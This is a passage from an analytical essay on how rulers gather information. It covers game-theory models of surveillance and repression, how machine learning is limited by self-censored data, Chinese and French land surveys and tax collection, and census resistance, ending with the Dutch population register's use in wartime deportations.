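In this model the opposition knows as little as the ruler, and this strongly affects the results. If the ruler of the moderate regime learned through surveillance whether he was popular, and nobody else did, then when unpopular he would sometimes call out the forces and sometimes bluff. With these numbers, his risk of falling after cheers would drop from 47 percent to about 21 percent.

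A partly rigged election would protect him better. Say he wins whenever he is popular and steals 74 percent of the elections he would otherwise lose. A victory then implies a 60 percent chance that he is popular, which is just enough to keep the opposition at home. His risk of falling is about 12 percent, and he never has to call out the forces. But the opposition must believe that he steals no more often than that, so he may need to let in election monitors or allow some real rivals on the ballot.

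### Buying off everyone or arresting a few

Successful protests usually need radicals to organise them and moderates to join in large numbers. A ruler who cannot tell the two apart can keep the moderates content by spending on things that everyone receives, such as welfare and public services. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that once digital surveillance lets the police identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than keeping everybody else content. Paying off the radicals instead would be expensive, and either side could break the bargain later.

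Xu sets out the theory in words, but an invented example shows how it works. Suppose a city has a million residents, ten of whom could organise an uprising. The services that keep the moderates content cost $10 per resident, or $10 million a year. Each arrest costs $20,000, including the resentment it causes. If only one arrest in a thousand catches an organiser, the police need 10,000 arrests to catch all ten, at a cost of $200 million, so the ruler keeps paying for services. If one arrest in ten catches an organiser, they need only 100 arrests, costing $2 million, and the ruler cuts the services. The two options cost the same when one arrest in fifty catches an organiser, so the ruler switches to arrests once the police do better than that.

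Most residents of this city never planned to protest and never meet the police, but they still lose their services. Those services were a concession the ruler made only because he could not tell these residents apart from ten other people.

Xu tested the theory on China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that began with population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. After the first phase ended in 2005, counties with a completed system spent roughly 4 to 12 percent more on public security than the others, and their welfare spending grew more slowly. The shortfall in other spending was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so moving money to security cannot easily explain it. Counties that piloted the cameras arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year, compared with an average of 0.13.

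These results fit the theory, but the spending data end in 2007. The ministry had also commended the early finishers for excellent work, so keener police may explain the results. Xu's adjustments for earlier trends make this less likely but do not rule it out. By 2017 the gap in arrests had closed, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because people had learned to hide.

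### Technology for both sides

Xu considers better surveillance while holding the public's access to the internet fixed. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, let technology help both sides, and get a different result. Their government puts effort r into preventive repression, which means stopping an opposition group before it can organise. The group puts effort e into mobilising. In their worked example, the government stops the group with probability r, and a group that gets past this stage brings the government down with probability e. This gives

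risk of downfall = e(1 − r)

Better technology, t, makes effort cheaper for both. The government's costs are r²/2t and the group's are e²/2t. The government does best by setting r = te, and the group by setting e = t(1 − r). In other words, the government works harder when it expects more opposition, but the group works less when it expects more repression. Solving the two equations together gives

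r = t²/(1 + t²) and e = t/(1 + t²)

| Technology (t) | Preventive repression (r) | Opposition effort (e) | Risk of downfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The risk rises at first and then falls, with a peak at t = √(1/3), or about 0.58. Someone who saw only the early part, when activists were using fax machines and then social media, could reasonably conclude that technology was bad for dictators. The exact path depends on the formulas that Dragu and Lupu chose for this example. More generally, they show that preventive repression rises with technology, even when the technology makes effort easier only for the opposition, because the government responds to the greater threat.

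A government that can choose which technologies to allow can avoid the dangerous early stage. Its risk of downfall declines from the start if t lowers only its own costs. The model also suggests that a decline in massacres and mass arrests could be bad news, because governments that stop protests from forming have fewer to crush.

The model's main omission is error. Its government never arrests the wrong person, so repression never creates new opponents the way arresting the fourth protester brought out the other nine.

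### Making strangers do the enforcing

*Digital Dystopia*, by the economist Jean Tirole (2020), describes how a ruler could get citizens to punish one another. People want to know whether a stranger is reliable before they hire or trade with them. The state could publish a score for this purpose, but give good scores only to people who are both reliable and politically obedient. An honest dissident would then look like a cheat, and some people who privately oppose the government would conform to protect their score. The state could also lower the score of anyone who associates with someone it has blacklisted.

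This scheme works best among strangers. Villagers who have dealt with one another for years already know who is reliable and have little use for the score. The state also has to stop private companies from publishing rival scores, which would be more useful because they would leave out politics. And it has to commit to a known formula, because if officials used the score simply to punish critics, it would carry no information about reliability and nobody would consult it.

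Tirole calls the paper an exercise in social science fiction and does not claim that any government has achieved this. If one did, its ruler would get more compliance but would not learn what people really thought, because obeying to protect a score is another form of preference falsification. The ruler would have no better idea of what would happen if the score stopped mattering.

### Bad news from below

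A ruler learns most things through officials, who have reasons to mislead him. An official who reports unrest admits a failure straight away, whereas one who hides it gets into trouble only if the unrest breaks out before his next posting. Punishing concealment more harshly will not help much if the ruler also punishes failure more harshly.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* notes that officials distort their reports to suit their superiors, leaving out incidents when leaders demand stability and exaggerating threats when they demand vigilance. Even modest omissions compound in a hierarchy. If each of four levels passes on bad news 80 percent of the time, the ruler hears it only 41 percent of the time.

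Machine learning could shorten this chain by giving the ruler summaries of the original complaints, but the ruler must also want competent advice. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a ruler but raises the stakes of losing power later. He therefore values loyalty over competence in his subordinates, which makes serious mistakes more likely. Easier access to information would not help this ruler much, because he has not chosen his advisers for their competence.

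The need to get around officials helps explain why some rulers tolerate things one might expect them to ban. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, mentions petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read. Newspapers and local elections can expose a bad official whose own reports are excellent, but they also inform the public. In the ten-person example, a newspaper that showed how many others were unhappy might convince nervous people that they would not be alone.

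Rulers therefore try to hear complaints without letting the complainers find one another. According to Dragu and Lupu, China's government allows people to criticise some of its policies online, which helps it gauge support, but censors content that might help them act together. Elections are harder to control. Augusto Pinochet, who had ruled Chile for 15 years, held a referendum in 1988 on extending his rule, which he was confident of winning but lost.

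If machine learning gives a ruler a private view of public opinion, he has less reason to tolerate these institutions, just as a ruler who can easily measure harvests has less reason to consult a council. Petition offices look vulnerable, and so do newspapers that survive only because they expose local officials. Elections may be more likely to survive, because a rigged election protects the ruler by changing what his opponents believe, and he cannot do that with information he keeps to himself.

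### Training a program on frightened people

A private view of public opinion is useful only if it is accurate. The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested in 2018 that machine learning could turn the concentration of information from a handicap of dictatorships into an advantage. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that machine learning is more likely to make a ruler's mistakes worse.

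The program learns from data that frightened citizens and ambitious officials produced. If people in an angry district have learned to keep quiet, the program may mistake the district for a contented one, because the posts from both look much alike. The ruler then ignores the district, its people get angrier, and the next round of data is no better. Democracies also use biased programs, but people there can criticise the results openly, which gives someone a chance to correct them.

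Farrell later described the essay's arguments as plausibility claims and pointed to a more careful test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a Chinese social media company's model of political sensitivity. Self-censorship had left too few examples of dangerous speech for such a model to learn from. Adding more censored posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved its accuracy significantly.

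Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments depend on freer countries for good data. They do, but this dependence probably doesn't burden them much. Developers now train large language models on text from all over the internet, so many of these models have already learned from uncensored writing. Bad information also doesn't have to bring a government down. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, for most of that time with much worse data than it has now.

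A ruler also does not have to rely on what people say in public. Phones record where people go, banks record what they buy, and private messages are usually more candid than public posts. Anyone can easily praise the leader, but faking a year of payments and journeys would mean rearranging one's life. Such records are very good evidence of where someone was and whom they met. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* accepts that AI can strengthen a regime when it is used to identify people the state already knows about.

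Such records are less helpful for predicting what people will do in a crisis. The fifth protester's payments and journeys are innocent, so they give little sign that this person would join a protest. Private messages are better evidence, but only while the senders believe they are private. Xu acknowledges that arrests based on surveillance could teach people to hide their views, which gives governments a reason to keep such arrests quiet. But a government that wants to deter people has to publicise at least some of them.

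A reputation for seeing everything can also deter people more than the technology's actual abilities would. In the ten-person example, it might make everyone want one more companion before acting, so that nobody starts. If the system then failed in public, the number of companions each person wants could fall for all ten at once.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* adds the problem that dangerous opponents are rare. In the invented city, a program that classified 99 percent of people correctly would find nearly all ten organisers but also flag about 10,000 harmless residents. Only one in a thousand flagged people would be an organiser, so the ruler would do better to keep paying for services. The article concludes that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

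A ruler does not need a perfect program, which may well be out of reach. Suppose a second program uses different data to check everyone the first one flagged, and is also right 99 percent of the time. It clears all but about 100 of the harmless people. The police could then arrest everyone left on the list for about $2.2 million, much less than the $10 million that services cost.

This works only if the two programs make unrelated mistakes. If one uses public posts and the other uses private messages, both could miss a conspirator who is careful about what he writes, and both might mistake a teenager's sarcasm for a threat. Data on payments and locations would help a ruler even if it were no more accurate than speech, because it tends to be wrong for different reasons.

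## Historical records of land surveys and tax collection

Governments spent money and decades of surveyors' work to gather information, and they often depended on people who preferred them not to have it. China and France left good records of how much this took and of who gained when the state lacked the information.

### The fish-scale maps

China's Ming dynasty (1368–1644) recorded land in fish-scale maps, named after how the plots looked on the page. Officials drew each plot separately, with its owner, dimensions and area, and then drew the whole village on one map. A landowner who shrank his field on paper would leave a gap next to his neighbours' fields, so it was hard to lie about a single plot. Owners also had a reason to want accurate maps, because the state used them to issue certificates of ownership. To set taxes, officials relied on a second set of records, the yellow registers,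 which listed each household's members and total holdings. Village elders filled in these registers, which were less reliable than the maps.

The Ming government updated its land maps across the country in 1387, but they went out of date as people sold, divided and cleared land. In 1581 the chief minister, Zhang Juzheng, began a new survey. He hired trained surveyors, paid them in advance and made them sign their sheets. He died before officials could combine the results nationally, but counties kept using them.

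The next dynasty, the Qing (1644–1911), never repeated the survey. It based its land taxes mainly on Ming account books, according to the historian Xiaoqun Xu in *State Revenue Extraction and Local Collection Expediency in Qing China* (2025). The economic historian Kent Deng writes in *Ultra-low Tax Regime in Imperial China, 1368-1911* (2021) that the fish-scale maps covered less than half of Qing territory.

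A lot of farmland was missing from the tax registers even under the Ming. According to Deng, the government taxed 851 million *mu* of farmland in 1393 (a *mu* is about a sixth of an acre) but only 413 million in 1426. The taxpaying population fell by only 15 percent, so people were probably still farming much of the land that was no longer registered, although Deng treats the decrease as a real decline in farming.

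Xiaoqun Xu describes one such case in Luyi, a county in Henan province. From 1389, floods drove soldiers off their farms there. Other people later reclaimed the land, but nobody taxed it until 1659. In 1564 the prefect responsible for Luyi complained that the tax quota missed some cultivated land and that the tax was easy to evade and unequal in its burden. The prefecture's official history still listed the same problems in 1754.

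Hidden wealth limited what the emperor could collect in tax. People who farmed unregistered land gained, but the emperor lost revenue and their neighbours paid more tax, since each county still had to fill its quota.

The Qing did without a survey for political reasons as well as cost. In 1712 the Kangxi emperor froze the main land and poll tax at 30 million taels of silver a year. After that, a survey could make the tax fairer but not raise the total unless the court broke its promise. In 1740 the court also banned provinces from surveying land on their own authority. *Qing Taxation* (2023), a post on the history blog Frog in a Well, quotes a passage that gives the Qianlong emperor's reasoning. If surveys did not lead to higher taxes, he asked, why would local governments spend money on them, and why did people fear them "as they fear fire or water hazards"?

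The legal historian Taisu Zhang argues in *The Ideological Foundations of Qing Taxation* that the Qing dynasty's fiscal weakness was fundamentally ideological. Its officials believed that farmers were already paying nearly all they could and that higher taxes would start a rebellion. Zhang estimates that government revenue fell from around 4 percent of the economy to barely 1 percent before the Opium War of 1839–42. The belief was therefore probably wrong by then, but the court was unlikely to find out because it refused to survey the land.

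Cheaper surveys probably would not have persuaded the Qing court to raise the land tax. A satellite can measure a field without alarming the village, which would have removed one of Qianlong's objections, but farmers would still have noticed a higher bill, and the court would still have feared rebellion. The tax stayed close to its eighteenth-century level until the dynasty was about to collapse.

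### One magistrate for 300,000 people

Even with a perfect map, China's emperor would not have known how much his officials were taking. The economist Tuan-Hwee Sng argues in *Size and dynastic decline* (2014) that China was too large for its rulers to monitor their officials, and that the rulers had to keep taxes low because those officials were already extorting so much.

An earlier draft of *Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng, 2011) describes how the extortion worked. The empire had about 1,500 counties, each under one magistrate, and by 1850 the average county had nearly 300,000 people. The court knew what each county owed but could not track individual households. A magistrate could add a tiny amount to everybody's bill, which few people noticed and even fewer thought worth contesting. He could also demand payment in copper coins at a bad exchange rate, or let his clerks reject a taxpayer's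 silver as impure.

He had to choose his victims carefully, because the gentry, who had passed an official examination or bought the equivalent degree, could get complaints to the court through its travelling inspectors. Commoners usually could not, so they paid the most.

Sng cites an estimate that the average magistrate in the early nineteenth century had an extra income of 30,000 taels a year, compared with an official income of at most about 2,300. Across all the counties, this extra income comes to 45 million taels, more than the roughly 40 million in tax silver that reached the treasury. Sng accepts that these figures are open to question, but even if the true amount was half as large, an enormous sum never reached the treasury.

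The court found it hard to punish magistrates for surcharges because some surcharges legitimately covered the cost of collecting taxes. That cost varied from place to place, so an official in Beijing could not easily tell a fair surcharge from theft. Punishing everyone who looked suspicious would also have driven honest people out of the service. Between 1736 and 1795 the court impeached over 400 officials for corruption but prosecuted very few of them.

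An invented example shows why this kept taxes low. Suppose peasants will revolt if they have to pay more than 10 taels per household. Near Beijing, officials are afraid of inspectors and steal only 2, so the emperor can collect 8. In a distant province, officials steal 6, so he can collect only 4. Now suppose the distant province prospers and its peasants can pay 12. If the officials take advantage of this to steal 9, the emperor has to cut his share to 3, even though the province is richer.

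As this argument implies, Sng finds that land tax per person was higher near Beijing than far away, even after adjusting for regional differences, and that counties near the capital were closer together. The dynasty's revenue also peaked early in the eighteenth century and then declined while the population kept growing. Sng and Moriguchi (2014), in *Asia's little divergence*, found that the rulers of Japan, a smaller country, taxed at higher rates than China's and provided more public goods.

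This evidence fits the theory but is not conclusive. The Qing inherited most of its tax quotas, so a province that gained many settlers after its quota was set would look lightly taxed regardless of its location. Japan also differed from China in many ways besides size.

Ma and Rubin offer another explanation, in which the emperor chose to know little. An absolute ruler cannot credibly promise not to confiscate his officials' wealth. If he pays them badly but does not build the administration needed to watch them, they can keep what they collect on the side with less fear that he will take it. On this view, easily obtained information could have hurt the emperor, because officials who knew he could see their takings might have demanded proper salaries or refused to serve.

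The emperor was limited here by his dependence on intermediaries. In Sng's model he already knows exactly what the peasants earn, so better measurement of fields would not help him. He would need to know what each household had handed over, which a modern government could learn from electronic payments. This information would have exposed the thefts, but somebody would still have had to replace the thieves and govern 300,000 people in each county. The court eventually lost control of its officials. Rebellions in the 1850s forced it to give much of its power to the provinces, and it never fully regained that power.

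### Local knowledge for outsiders

China rotated magistrates as it did other officials, a practice that helped protect the emperor. The court sent them outside their home regions and usually moved them after three to five years, so a new magistrate knew very little about his county.

Many officials in imperial China began a new post by reading the local gazetteer, an encyclopedia of the county or prefecture. It covered geography, history, families, customs and past disputes, and could run to thousands of pages. Gazetteers were expensive to produce. *Local Knowledge and State Development* (Li, Liu and Ma, 2026) reports that 57 people worked on one county's gazetteer in 1521, and that another in 1640 cost 298 taels of silver, nearly ten times a magistrate's nominal annual salary.

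Li and colleagues counted 7,860 gazetteers that scholars compiled between about 220 and 1842, and compared 267 prefectures. Prefectures with twice as many gazetteers had about 43 percent more courier stations, and their later share of the empire's taxes was about 29 percent larger. The gazetteers seem to have stayed useful when the state modernised, since prefectures with twice as many also got about 42 percent more telegraph stations after 1842. In 1896 the governor of Hunan used gazetteer maps to route a telegraph line around good farmland and ancestral graves.

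Richer and better-governed places could afford more gazetteers, so the books might simply be a sign of strong local administration. Li and colleagues try to rule this out by adjusting for population, farmland quality and the number of local scholars. They also find that detailed county gazetteers predict more than prefectural summaries of the same area, and that recent editions predict more than old ones. Both results make sense if officials were using the information. Because neighbouring prefectures competed to produce gazetteers, the study also uses the number in neighbouring prefectures to predict the number in each prefecture. This check is less convincing, because neighbours also share trade routes and rebellions.

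Another problem is that most of the tax figures are quotas, so they measure what the court demanded more directly than what it received. The results for courier and telegraph stations avoid this problem.

Peculiar local topics in the books, which a central form would not have covered, predicted state-building about as well as routine topics such as households and farmland. Scott showed how states damaged villages by ignoring local knowledge, but Chinese officials were able to use such knowledge to govern. A ruler with a language model that can read thousands of local records might therefore gain a good deal from them without first putting them into a standard form.

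But the people who wrote gazetteers had interests in what they recorded. Xiaoqun Xu shows this with a dispute in Luyi over estates that had belonged to Ming princes. Officials were spreading the tax on this land over more taxpayers, including people in other counties. Luyi's landowners complained for eight decades, and in 1750 three men stopped the Qianlong emperor's convoy to hand him a petition. A court sentenced one of them to a hundred blows and three years of penal servitude, but spared the other two the beating because of their age.

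Courts used gazetteers as evidence in disputes like this, so local elites and magistrates in the rival counties slanted them in their own side's favor. A program that read all the gazetteers could find the contradictions but not necessarily identify which side was right. The petitioners failed mainly because the higher authorities, who knew how the tax was being spread, allowed it since it filled the quota with little effort.

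### Tax farming in China and France

The Qing used a form of tax farming for the rice that fed its officials and soldiers in the north. Eight provinces owed Beijing 4 million *shi* a year (about 290,000 tonnes). The court left collection to village gentry and did not investigate as long as the full amount arrived. Deng reports that the gentry collected at least another 10 million *shi* and kept it, so less than a third of the rice collected went to the state.

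The court had at least a rough idea of what its intermediaries were taking. A report to the throne in the 1830s stated that the gentry involved were making an average of 100 taels a year each, about as much as a government minister's pay. The gentry could also block rice shipments and bring false accusations against officials who annoyed them. With better accounts, the court would have known exactly how much it was losing, but it would still have needed someone else to collect the rice.

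In France, a company of financiers called the General Farm leased from the king the right to collect the salt tax, customs duties and other indirect taxes, and to run the tobacco monopoly, usually for six years at a time. A king who knew how much the taxes yielded could have bargained for a higher price, but he would still have needed the company's offices, armed guards and loans. The revolutionaries abolished the General Farm in 1791, more for political reasons than because the state had learned to measure its revenue.

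The French crown collected direct taxes through its own officials but had few of them. Sng cites a figure of 3,000 under Louis XIV, or one for every 7,700 people. In much of the country, the crown set a total for each parish, and villagers divided it by judging one another's means. Nobles and clergy were largely exempt from the *taille*. Some regions, especially in the south, had their own cadastres, but privileged elites opposed attempts to create a comprehensive one.

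The nobility's tax exemptions were set by law, so no survey could have ended them. Nobles had no need to hide land from a tax they did not owe. But a national cadastre could have shown everyone else how much the exemptions cost them, which gave nobles a good reason to oppose one.

The Revolution removed the privilege, and in 1791 it created a land tax that was supposed to take the same proportion of everyone's income from land. But nobody had reliable figures for that income, and local people had good reason to understate it. Anne Degrave (2024), in *The Limits of Informational Capacity*, cites an official report from 1817 showing that the average rate was 16.6 percent in the department of Cantal but 10 percent in neighbouring Haute-Loire. Within departments, some taxpayers paid as little as 2.4 percent and others paid 50 percent. In this case hidden wealth did limit the state, and a survey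 was the obvious remedy.

### Forty years of mapping

In 1802 Napoleon's government began mapping blocks of land by use, such as wheat, vines or forest, which was cheaper than mapping each owner's land separately. This disappointed landowners, who mainly wanted to know whether they were paying more tax than their neighbours. In 1807 the government started again and set out to map every plot in France.

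Each year, officials in every department chose one or two cantons, groups of about a dozen communes. In the first year, surveyors mapped the boundaries of each commune. Over the next year or more, they mapped the individual properties, and then state-appointed experts valued each one. By the time Napoleon fell in 1814, they had covered about a third of the country.

The restored monarchy was much less enthusiastic. Its supporters disliked the centralisation and thought the maps would confirm the revolutionaries' confiscations of land. The government cut the funding, and a law of 1821 changed the whole project.

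| | Before the 1821 law | After the 1821 law |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the survey | A national programme | Optional |
| Who paid | Central government | The departments |
| Who valued the land | Experts appointed by the state | Local landowners |
| What it could make fairer | Taxes between places and within them | Taxes within each commune only |

Surveyors finished mapping the last communes in about 1846, when the earliest maps were almost forty years old. Clerks recorded changes of ownership in the registers but did not redraw the maps when owners divided or merged plots. A general revision began only in 1930.

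Degrave used the digitised maps to date the survey in 2,697 cantons and then looked for its effects. As surveyors covered more of a department's land, the department collected slightly less land tax. It should have collected more if the cadastre had made the state better at taxing. Departments also spent no less on billeting soldiers with people who had not paid, which suggests that collecting had not become any easier.

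These figures cover whole departments, so they could miss gains in particular places. Degrave looked for such gains by comparing neighbouring communes on either side of a boundary. State experts had valued the land on one side, and landowners had valued it on the other. In 1881, direct tax receipts per person were about 3.5 percent higher on the side with the centralised survey. That side also tended to be flatter and closer to administrative capitals. Degrave adjusted for these differences but could not rule out others. Even if the survey caused the whole increase, the gain was small for such a large undertaking.

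The survey did have other uses. Cantons with a centralised survey were about 3.6 percent more likely to have a public works project five years later, and communes seem to have rented out or sold more of their common land, as Scott would have expected.

*The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026), the published version of the study, concludes that the benefits of legibility may stay local when politics is unstable. A national reform needs several successive governments to support it, and French governments fell in 1814, 1815 and 1830, during the survey. A commune could use its new map whoever was in power. Degrave also suggests that the cadastre strengthened the state's local reach even though it failed as a broad tax reform.

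If the survey had taken two years instead of nearly forty, Napoleon could have revalued all of France before he fell, and his successors would have had to undo a working system. Faster surveys may therefore matter most to a reformer who does not expect to be in power for long. Machine learning can already do part of this work quickly. *A deep learning approach to Cadastral Computing* (Ares Oliveira, di Lenardo and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that turns scanned Napoleonic maps into a database without human help.

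### What landowners would not let the state record

The French state lost interest in the land tax partly because of local opposition. In the communes where Napoleon's experts had already finished, the government had the valuations it wanted. But some of these communes found that their taxes had gone up and complained to the restored monarchy, which agreed not to use the new valuations and cancelled the changes.

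The 1821 law then ensured that less of it would exist in future. Surveyors kept measuring boundaries, which landowners found useful, but landowners now decided what the land was worth. The cost of surveying does not explain this change in who controlled the record. Landowners had a political reason to keep the tax low as well as a financial one. Until 1848 only men who paid enough direct tax could vote, so a higher land tax would have let more people into the electorate. The state turned instead to indirect taxes, which rose from about 20 percent of its ordinary revenue to around 60 percent by the 1820s.

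France was not unusual in this. Degrave notes that Sweden began a cadastre in 1628 and never used it directly to revise taxes. In twentieth-century Colombia and Brazil, landowners who could not stop the state from registering land used the registers to reduce their taxes and strengthen their property claims. In Colombia, local elites influenced the cadastres until 1935, when the state centralised the work. The historian Nadine Vivier, whom Degrave quotes, thought that German, Dutch and Italian states used the French model effectively, so the method could work where governments were willing to use it.

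After 1821, the need to bargain for landowners' support limited French governments more than hidden wealth did, and they kept land taxes low and predictable partly to get that support. A program that estimates land values from sale prices and satellite images would make it much harder for landowners to understate what they own, because officials would not have to rely on the owners' reports. It would not have helped a tax official in 1821, because the legislators who passed that year's law could just as easily have forbidden him to use it.

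## Historical records of censuses and population registers

Taxpayers are harder to record than their land because they can leave, hide a son or lie about who lives in the house. For centuries people kept themselves out of official records in these ways, but this became much harder once states kept continuous registers of named residents. German occupiers took over one such register in the Netherlands in 1940 and used it to find people to deport.

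### Flight and evasion

In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argues that the hills between Vietnam and north-eastern India, now home to about 100 million people, filled up over two thousand years with people who had run away from the valley kingdoms. Those kingdoms were short of labour. They took captives in war and demanded unpaid work, and in Siam officials tattooed commoners to show which lord they belonged to. Scott thinks that hill people also chose ways of living that made them hard to tax. They moved their fields every few years and grew root crops such as cassava, which can stay in the ground until the tax collector has gone.

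Some historians think Scott exaggerates. In *A Zone of Refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010), Victor Lieberman objects that Scott made little use of Burmese-language sources. He also points out that people in the interior of Borneo lived much the same way without a strong lowland kingdom nearby to flee. Steep slopes and poor soil may therefore explain a good deal of what Scott attributes to escape. Some people certainly fled to the hills, but it is unclear how many, or how much flight shaped the societies there.

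Scott says his argument stops applying after about 1950, when roads, aircraft and telephones brought officials into the hills. These mostly improved the state's physical reach. A valley king presumably knew that runaways lived in the hills above him, but a list of their names would not have helped his soldiers get there.

People who could not leave avoided taxes in other ways. When Russia taxed each household, peasants crowded several families under one roof, and a count in 1710 found about a fifth fewer households than in 1678. Part of the fall was due to war and forced labour, which had driven many peasants away. Peter the Great's government then switched to a tax on each male, so merging households no longer reduced their tax, although villages and landlords could still leave men off the list.

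In Napoleonic France, mayors drew up draft lists from birth records. To avoid service, some young men hid in the forests. Others married, because the army spared married men, or cut off their trigger fingers. The historian Isser Woloch argues that the state had largely overcome this resistance by 1811, partly by billeting soldiers on the families of missing men. Officials could identify these families from the lists, but they needed the soldiers to make parents give up their sons.

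### Marriage papers in France

People also stayed out of the records because getting into them was difficult. Revolutionary France took registration of births, marriages and deaths away from the Catholic Church in 1792, and couples then needed a civil official to marry legally. In *Literacy and State–Society Interactions in Nineteenth-Century France*, Zhang and Lee ask whether people who could read were more likely to deal with these officials.

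One study examines an unusual kind of marriage, between a widowed person and a sibling of the dead spouse. The law banned such marriages unless the couple obtained a dispensation. The government approved over 99 percent of requests, but one prosecutor listed thirteen required documents, including birth certificates going back to the grandparents, an extract from the cadastre, tax returns, and a certificate of good morals from the mayor. Couples could live together instead, but only a legal marriage could reunite property that the first spouse's death had divided.

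Zhang and Lee compare French departments at 13 dates between 1836 and 1896. They measure literacy from the draft lottery, where every 20-year-old man had to declare whether he could read. Where literacy grew faster, these marriages became a larger share of all remarriages. In the version with the most controls, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the figures typically vary) in literacy went with a rise of about 0.39 standard deviations in the share.

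Schools taught patriotism as well as reading, so literate people might have dealt with officials out of loyalty. Departments where literacy rose did have fewer draft dodgers, but adjusting for draft dodging hardly changed the result for marriages. Past literacy also predicted later marriages, but past marriages did not predict later literacy. The evidence is still indirect because the figures do not record whether the couples who applied could read. These marriages were also rare, averaging only about 25 in every 1,000 remarriages.

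If Zhang and Lee are right, the French state lacked some information about its citizens because they had trouble with forms. Couples who managed the paperwork gave officials a file on their family, land and income voluntarily, because they wanted the certificate. Language models that explain and fill in forms could remove much of this difficulty. More people would then give the state their information, provided it offered something they wanted.

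### Two refusals to be counted

In Britain, opponents stopped a census before it could begin. In 1753 Thomas Potter, a member of Parliament, proposed an annual count of the population, including the number of poor people receiving parish relief. William Thornton, the member for York, called the plan "totally subversive of the last remains of English liberty". He warned that it would help the government to tax and conscript people, and would show foreign enemies how weak the country was. He said that if an official came to count his household, he would have his servants duck the man in the horse pond. The bill passed the Commons but lapsed when the session ended without the Lords' approval.

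Britain held its first census in 1801, when war and bad harvests had made ministers anxious about how many people the country had to feed. Parishes sent London only totals, and the central government did not collect names until 1841. Thornton and the other opponents of a census had therefore delayed one by almost half a century. The delay did not keep taxes low, because governments relied heavily on excise duties, which an officer could collect from a brewer without knowing who drank the beer.

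West Germans organised a much larger protest against a census planned for April 1983. Hundreds of local groups called for a boycott. The law would have let officials use census forms to check and correct the local registers of residents, so an answer given for statistical purposes could have had consequences for the person who gave it.

The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before it was due. In December it ruled that the constitution's protection of dignity and personal freedom includes a right to informational self-determination, under which people can in principle decide when and how far to disclose their personal data. A law can limit this right for an important public purpose, which it must state clearly. The judges reasoned that no piece of data is trivial once computers can combine it with others. They also thought that people might not attend a meeting if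 they expected the authorities to record their presence. The court accepted most of the census but struck down the comparison with the registers.

West Germany held a revised census in 1987. Activists called for another boycott, but most people filled in the form. For its next census, in 2011, Germany took most of the information from existing registers and questioned only a sample of households. People outside the sample had no form to refuse, so refusal is now a much weaker protection than it was in 1983. The court's ruling still protects them because it restricts what officials may do with data they already hold. How officials may use such data has become an issue again as governments pool their databases.

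### The Dutch population register

Dutch municipalities have kept registers of their residents since 1850, according to *Population register data* (2017) from CBS, the national statistics office. They compiled the first registers from the 1849 census. Clerks recorded each person's birth, marital status, occupation and religion, and every later change, according to IISG's *HSN Data Sources*. In the late 1930s, municipalities began keeping a separate card for each resident.

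Two senior officials, Methorst and Lentz, had promoted the new system. Their *The National Census and the New Unified System Introduced in the Netherlands* (1936) described a register as a collection of "paper people" who represented the real ones whenever the authorities wanted information. According to DataEthics' *Population Improvement 2.0*, Methorst wanted to use statistics to plan and improve the population, a normal ambition at the time.

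Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940. The cabinet fled to Britain, but the population registers stayed, along with the clerks who kept them and Lentz, who ran the inspectorate that supervised the clerks' work.

The occupiers first planned to compile a list of all Jews from the local registers, without asking Jews to cooperate. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) describes how Lentz talked them out of it. The cards recorded only whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, while the Nazis classified people by their grandparents. Lentz told the occupiers that tracing everyone's descent through the older registers would take years. In January 1941 the occupiers instead ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to the local mayor within a month.

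Very few people refused. Many assumed that the authorities could easily find the information in government files anyway, and that neighbours and colleagues already knew. The register's reputation for completeness helped the occupiers get information it did not contain.

Lentz's office checked the forms and sent corrections to 324 of the 526 municipalities that had submitted them. By late August 1941 its central register held 160,820 people. Wimmer, a senior German official, recommended the register to every branch of the administration, police and courts. He noted that clerks could log changes of address quickly because it was closely connected to the ordinary registers.

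Clerks marked a "J" on the personal cards of people the Nazis counted as full Jews, and put a clip on top of each card so they could find it at once. These people also had to carry identity cards marked with a "J". In 1942 the occupiers had municipalities send alphabetical lists of Jewish residents, with exact addresses, to the office in charge of deportations. Most victims then received a summons at the address on file, or police came there to take them away.

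Officials also used the records to check people's claims. In 1941, 18,886 people whom the Nazis counted as full Jews had reported having a non-Jewish spouse. The inspectorate thought this number was too high. In September 1942, when such a marriage could exempt someone from deportation, the occupiers made these people declare their marriages again, and by late November only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes suggests that without the original count, perhaps nobody would have noticed a problem and thousands more people would have qualified for exemption.

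On the evening of 27 March 1943, nine members of a resistance group, disguised as police officers, attacked the Amsterdam population registry. The group forged identity cards, which officials could expose by checking them against the register. Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam* describes how the attackers overpowered the guards, threw the papers into a pile, poured fuel over it and set explosives. They completely destroyed only 15 percent of the data, but nobody could use the archive for a long time, and sympathetic clerks took advantage of the disorder to insert false entries. Someone betrayed the group, and the Germans shot almost all the attackers and their helpers that July.

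The attack came eight months after the deportations began, and other offices had copies of much of the data. The deportation office had its own file, and the inspectorate in The Hague kept a receipt for every identity card, with a photograph and signature. British aircraft destroyed the inspectorate's building in April 1944. Anne Frank House reports that the raid killed 59 employees, including some who had been secretly altering documents to protect people.

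### Did the register raise the death toll?

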